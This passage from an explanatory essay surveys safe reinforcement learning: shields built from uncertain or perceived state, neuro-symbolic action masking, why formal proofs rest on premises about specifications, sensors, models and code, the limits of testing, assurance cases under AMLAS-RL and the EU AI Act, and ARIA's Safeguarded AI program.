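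Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a range for each probability and calculate risk from the most harmful values. If neither machine fails in 20 steps, the standard 95% interval for each machine's failure probability runs from 0 to 16.8%. The risk of losing both could then be as high as 0.168 × 0.168, or 2.8%, so a shield with a 1% limit would make the agent reboot one of them. After 50 failures in 1,000 steps for each machine, the upper end falls to about 6.5% and the worst-case risk to 0.4%, so the shield would allow other actions.

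The guarantee has two parts. If there are $\psi$ transition probabilities to learn, and each interval misses the true value with probability at most $\tau$, then

$$P(\text{every true probability lies in its interval}) \ge 1 - \psi\tau$$

Whenever they all do, every policy that obeys the shield breaks the specification with probability at most $p$ in the real environment. This limit covers the whole run because the shield also uses a risk budget. With $p = 1\%$ and $\psi\tau = 5\%$, the samples have at least a 95% chance of producing a shield that keeps the risk at or below 1%. The theorem guarantees no limit if the samples are misleading.

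This takes many trials because there are so many probabilities to estimate. For 95% confidence that the intervals for 1,000 probabilities are all right, each interval has to be right with probability 99.995%. At that level, an action that has led to no crashes in 100 trials could still have up to a 10% chance of causing one. The upper limit falls to 1.05% after 1,000 trials without a crash and to 0.05% after 20,000.

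No number of trials can prove that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability that applies to every possible transition. If the designer assumes a minimum of 1 in 1,000 and a brake fails once in a million uses, the safety guarantee doesn't cover that failure.

The researchers sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times on versions of three small tasks. Shields that treated estimates as exact often earned high rewards, but frequently missed the required level of safety when there were few or moderately many samples. Shields that used intervals met that level in every test. Their rewards started low and approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the number of samples grew. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield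 could meet the required level.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the tests. The samples came from a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but a guarantee based on simulated samples holds only for the simulator. Collecting the samples on a real robot instead would require trying the dangerous actions too.

Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for large problems, in which the shield estimates the risk of an action by running DreamerV3's learned model forward. In the submarine game Seaquest, one of the rules was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent earned more reward than rival methods and rarely broke the rule. But the shield guarantees safety only if the learned model's predictions are accurate enough, which nobody proved.

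### When the shield gets the state wrong

A shield with a perfect model can still make mistakes if it receives the wrong state. Suppose machines 2, 3 and 7 are up and machine 8 is down, but a faulty monitor reports that machine 8 is up. The shield calculates a 0.25% risk for leaving both machines alone and allows it under the 1% limit, but the true risk is 4.8%.

The strict shield for the ring stays safe despite this error, because rebooting machine 3 or 8 is safe whatever the monitor reports. Könighofer and colleagues describe a more general version of this approach for agents that see only part of the state. The shield permits only actions that are provably safe whatever the unseen part is. As with the unseen pit, there may be few such actions, or none.

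Shielding is harder when the agent's input comes from a camera. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to locate the objects in an image that matter for safety, and built a shield that uses their positions. The policy still receives the whole image, so nobody has to specify the objects that matter only for reward. The detector needs little data, since the researchers trained it on artificial scenes made from one picture of each object and one background.

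Their shield allows for a limited error in the positions. In their simplest example, a vehicle approaches an obstacle at speed $v$, can brake at rate $B$, and chooses a new acceleration $a$ every $T$ seconds. If $d$ is the measured distance and $\epsilon$ the margin for error, the shield permits $a$ only if

$$2B(d - \epsilon) > v^2 + (a + B)(aT^2 + 2Tv)$$

With a margin of 1 m, the car approaching a wall at 10 m/s has the same 16 m threshold as before for keeping its speed. To accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs a measured gap of more than 18.35 m. A proof checker confirms that the rule prevents a collision in the model.

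The car can still crash if the detector overestimates the distance to the wall by more than the margin. If the detector misses the wall, the shield has no distance to check. Hunt and colleagues' theorem assumes that neither error occurs, and its conclusion applies to the detected positions. The specification must include a large enough margin to protect the real objects.

The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments, including some where the highest-scoring policy is unsafe. The shielded agents never entered an unsafe state during training, and their rewards remained competitive. The environments were visually simple enough for a very small detector, so the results are only weak evidence that the method would work with camera images of a busy street.

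### Learned symbols and masks

Hunt and colleagues' detector learns from labeled positions. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use much less supervision. In their version of Sudoku, the agent sees pictures of handwritten digits and has to place numbers without repeating one in any row or column. The designer supplies these rules but doesn't label the digits. The agent finds out only whether a move led to a violation, and from this it learns to describe the board in symbols. It then applies the rules to that description and masks moves that break them.

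Each table cell gives the final reward and the share of episodes with at least one illegal move. PPO uses no mask, and PLPG, an earlier method, learns a softer mask.

| Task | PPO | PLPG | Learned symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | −5.2 / 100% | −3.3 / 18.3% | 2.7 / 4.3% |
| Ten queens | −0.6 / 100% | −1.6 / 98.2% | 1.0 / 1.5% |
| Graph coloring, fourth graph | −2.3 / 100% | −2.1 / 11.2% | 1.0 / 0.2% |
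| Sudoku from pictures, 5 × 5 | −2.2 / 100% | −1.4 / 53.7% | 0.8 / 2.5% |

The rules also helped the agent learn faster. After training on a single illegal move, it became less likely to make four related moves, while an agent trained with only a penalty learned to avoid just that one move.

The method guarantees that its description of the board is consistent, because its circuit gives zero probability to any description that breaks the rules of the domain, such as one with two numbers in the same square. But a consistent description can still be wrong. If the network reads a 1 as a 4, and a 4 in that square breaks no rule, the mask may let the agent place another 1 in the same row. The agent also has to make illegal moves to learn which ones to mask, and its violation rate was highest early in training. Learning this way is acceptable in a puzzle but not when the first violation could injure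 someone.

A designer who already knows the rules can keep them outside the network. Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, tested three ways of using the same rules for when an agent may pick up a key, open a box or grasp a block. The first version applied the rules only after training, the second applied them during training as well, and the third trained a network to reproduce them. In a maze with hidden keys, the agent succeeded 88.8% of the time without the rules, 90.0% with the first version, 98.2% with the second and 93.8% with the third.

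The two versions with external rules never take one of these actions unless its recorded conditions are true, however badly the policy is trained. The learned version lacks this guarantee because its copy of the rules is approximate. Keeping the rules outside the network was therefore safer, and in this maze the best external version also succeeded more often than the learned one.

Perception errors can still make the external rules fail. If a robot's sensors place its gripper above a block when it is 3 cm to one side, the condition for grasping appears to be met, and the gripper closes on nothing or on a neighboring object. Oswald and colleagues' external rules also trigger actions as soon as their conditions appear to hold, so a false reading can cause a grasp that the policy did not select.

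## What else must be shown before a system can be called safe?

A proof about a learned policy shows that the system meets its specification if certain premises are true. Four premises nearly always matter: the specification describes what people want, the symbols in the software match the world, the model of the environment is accurate, and the deployed code is the code the researchers proved correct.

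A false premise can cause harm however good the proof is. If the proof allows a failure probability of $\delta$, and premise $i$ is false on a share $\epsilon_i$ of a robot's trips, then

$$P(\text{harm on a trip}) \le \delta + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3 + \epsilon_4$$

Suppose each premise is true on 99% of trips. Even with $\delta = 0$, the engineers can guarantee safety on only 96% of trips, and a stronger proof can't raise that number.

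### The specification

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. The bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the code that connected verified parts to everything else. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered.

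Mistakes in specifications are easy to make and hard to notice. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe a simulated delivery vehicle with a code $m$ for its current situation, where 2 means a collision and 3 means that it has reached its goal. Two of their formal requirements, as printed, are

$$P[m=2] \ge 0.6 \qquad\qquad P[m=3] \le 0.1$$

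Read literally, these require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of its missions and reach its goal on at most 10%. The printed reward formula has a similar error, because it subtracts a cost of −10 for a collision, which adds ten points. The researchers clearly meant the opposite in both cases, and their results are consistent with that. But verification software checks whatever formula it receives, so it could prove that these requirements hold for a vehicle that nearly always crashes.

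Another of their requirements limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 timesteps, but the researchers checked only the average. A vehicle that spent 31 timesteps there on half its missions and none on the others would average 15.5 and pass. Readers may well miss such faults, since the participants in the capture-the-flag study usually approved specifications that allowed their team to lose.

### The symbols

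A rule such as "don't point a knife at a person" is easy to state, but a robot has to judge from camera images whether it is breaking the rule. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, trained a network to make such judgments. A standard detector first finds the objects in an image. The network then estimates the probability that statements such as "the robot is holding scissors" and "the scissors are close to a person" are true, and rules written by experts combine these estimates. If the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, the software multiplies them to get 0.72 as the estimate that both are true. The network can learn from labels that mark only whether a scene breaks a rule, so people don't have to label every statement.

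The system judged whether scenes were safe in seven separate tasks and was right 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. It did worst on the task about pointing objects at people. Across all the tasks together, it was right 92% of the time, while the best general-purpose vision-language model in the comparison was right 55% of the time.

This is a big improvement, but an 8% error rate is high for judgments that a safety proof relies on. A robot that checked one image per second would misjudge about five a minute, although the errors would probably come in bursts because successive images look alike. Accuracy also counts false alarms and missed dangers equally, although a missed danger is much more likely to injure someone.

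The evidence for individual statements is weaker, because each type was tested on only five images. Even if the network judged all five correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 45%, since a network with that error rate would still get all five right about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). The rules also can't account for objects the detector misses, a problem shared by shields that read images.

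### The environment

*Case Study* (2019) tested the accuracy of an environment model with a small racing car. The researchers tried twelve neural network controllers, each designed to steer the car round a corner in a real hallway using distances from a laser scanner. For seven of them, verification software had proved that the car would never come within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run. For the other five, the software had crashed or run out of time.

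The model didn't account for reflections. In the real hallway, some surfaces reflected the laser beams away, so the scanner reported open space where there was a wall. The table shows the total number of runs in which the car hit a wall, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed.

| Controllers | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
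| Seven verified | 6 of 70 runs | 23 of 70 runs |
| Five not verified | 5 of 50 runs | 21 of 50 runs |

With the surfaces exposed, one verified controller crashed in all 10 runs and another in 8 of 10. Overall, the verified controllers crashed nearly as often as the others. The learning algorithm was a much better predictor of crashes, since controllers from one algorithm crashed in 6 of 60 exposed runs and those from the other in 38 of 60. The difficulty of the proof was also somewhat predictive. For the two verified controllers that crashed most, the software had to divide the starting positions more finely to complete the proof.

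Engineers can inspect a hand-written model for missing effects such as reflections, but this is harder when a network has learned the model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. For example, a model that correctly predicts every wall except a glass one could have excellent average accuracy and still lead a robot into the glass.

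### The code

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round after nearly every operation, so even the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that such differences are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' safety proofs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) found that none of the verifiers tested could be relied on for networks as deployed.

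Better tools could probably fix this. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that checking a network with rounding against a specification made of linear conditions is in NP, as it is with exact arithmetic.

The software that checks the proof can have faults too. In July 2026, the developers of the proof checker Lean (2026) fixed a bug that could make it accept a false theorem, although someone would have had to exploit it deliberately. A proof about a program also doesn't normally cover the supporting code that runs it. In April 2026, for example, Lean needed a fix for a memory error in the code that its programs use to read files.

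### Why testing can't fill the gap

A test on the real machine checks every premise at once, because it uses the real code, sensors and surroundings. But it can reveal only failures that are common enough to turn up. The calculation for 30 episodes of a changed Atari game works for any number $n$ of independent runs. If none of them fails, the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is

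$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 runs without a failure, which would take one robot 5.7 years of continuous operation at ten minutes per run. If one run fails, they need about 474,000 in total. If the engineers retrain the policy, the count starts again. The runs also have to resemble those in deployment, so 300,000 quick runs in a simulator wouldn't be enough.

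Testers can use a proof to decide what to measure, which makes testing more efficient. For the car approaching a wall, they could measure how far the sensor overstates the gap and how quickly the brakes slow the car. Every run then provides useful data, whereas a safe run provides very little if testers only count crashes. Finding rare sensor or brake faults would still take a great many runs.

### Assurance cases

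An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It can combine proofs, test results and expert judgment, and it should make clear which claim each piece of evidence supports. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building assurance cases for machine learning. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, which has six stages. The last column of the table gives the evidence that a structured agent could add.

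| Stage | Evidence required | What structure could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component, based on hazards of the whole system | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can build and test | Named objects, which make some rules easier to write |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, testing and verification, with reasons why the training experience is adequate | A symmetry that reduces the number of cases to cover |
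| 4. Model learning | A record of design choices, including the reward, and the developers' test results | A readable policy, which may reveal a shortcut |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Proofs about decisions, modules or a shield |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of its errors | Named quantities, which make the log easier to interpret |

The third stage differs most from the original process, because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data as it acts. The team has to plan what the agent will experience instead of collecting fixed datasets. The verification team writes a separate plan that the developers can't see, so they can't tune the agent to pass it.

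Imrie and colleagues illustrate the stages with their delivery vehicle, whose neural network receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The vehicle must reach its goal before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions, and spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. The model-checking row comes from a simplified model of the vehicle's behavior, with probabilities estimated from 5,000 runs.

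| Test | Runs | Reached goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two of the three requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the third stage, so their vehicle never reaches deployment. The process worked because the independent team looked for a difficult situation that the developers' averages had hidden.

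Even the passing results are uncertain. With 500 runs, a measured success rate of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 65%. If the true rate were 60.4%, showing with 95% confidence that it was above 60% would take about 40,000 runs. The lower success rate near the obstacle could also be due to chance, but the time in unsafe zones rose by half, which is a clearer warning.

Structure could strengthen parts of this case. Building in mirror symmetry would halve the number of layouts testers need, provided the real wheels behave alike. A shield based on stopping distance could prevent collisions if its distances were accurate. But neither would show that a 60% success rate is acceptable, or that the goods can withstand 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone.

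The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also requires a broad body of evidence, but not formal proofs. Under Articles 9 to 15, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, test it against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and keep documentation and logs. The system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, people must be able to oversee it, and those who use it must be able to interpret its output. A readable policy could help with oversight and interpretation, but the provider would still have to meet the other requirements.

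### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to rely much more on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The main attraction is that people wouldn't have to understand or trust the AI system.

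The obvious objection is that the physical world is very hard to model. The proposal requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. A model of the corridors, wheels and brakes might be enough to prove that a hospital robot never drives into anyone. But to prove that no delivery harms a patient, the model would also have to cover how nurses read labels and how patients react to drugs. If the model allows every reaction that nobody can rule out, almost no delivery will be provably safe, but if it leaves out the rare ones, the guarantee won't cover them. To find out which reactions are rare, researchers would again have to observe a very large number of cases.

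Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the world model doesn't have to be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the intended use. This argument is good for the robot's driving, but much weaker for an AI system that gives anyone advice on any subject.

Another possible answer is to measure the model's errors and watch for new ones. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic one for verification. It cites early work that measures the error introduced by this simplification. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research program's plan from May 2026, Ammann suggests checking during operation whether observations still fit the model. Such a monitor might have helped the racing car, because a wall shouldn't vanish between readings. But a monitor can detect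 a false premise only when the system is already relying on it, so the system also needs a safe way to stop.

Ammann directs the program, as Dalrymple did before her, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it with £59 million. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper", which would let the AI act only with a mathematical guarantee. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that set out to develop these guarantees for fields such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

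The program has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it dropped a planned £18 million machine learning project because he expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then canceled the second phase of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

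By 2026, two of the application projects had reported mostly groundwork. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, a supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two outputs from a power grid project. One is a learning method for coordinating many grid-connected devices, and the other uses reinforcement learning to adjust data centers' power use to help keep the grid stable. The page doesn't describe either as having a formal guarantee, although it gives the lack of safety guarantees as the reason industry hasn't adopted this kind of learning.

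ARIA changed course mainly because AI was advancing so quickly, which is little evidence that the proofs can't work. But ARIA canceled the phase that would have most directly tested the approach against the objection about the physical world. Software is an easier case because much of the "world" is a computer whose behavior engineers have already specified. Ammann cites an American defense program in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. ARIA is now looking for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and plans to have a separate team attack each finished system.
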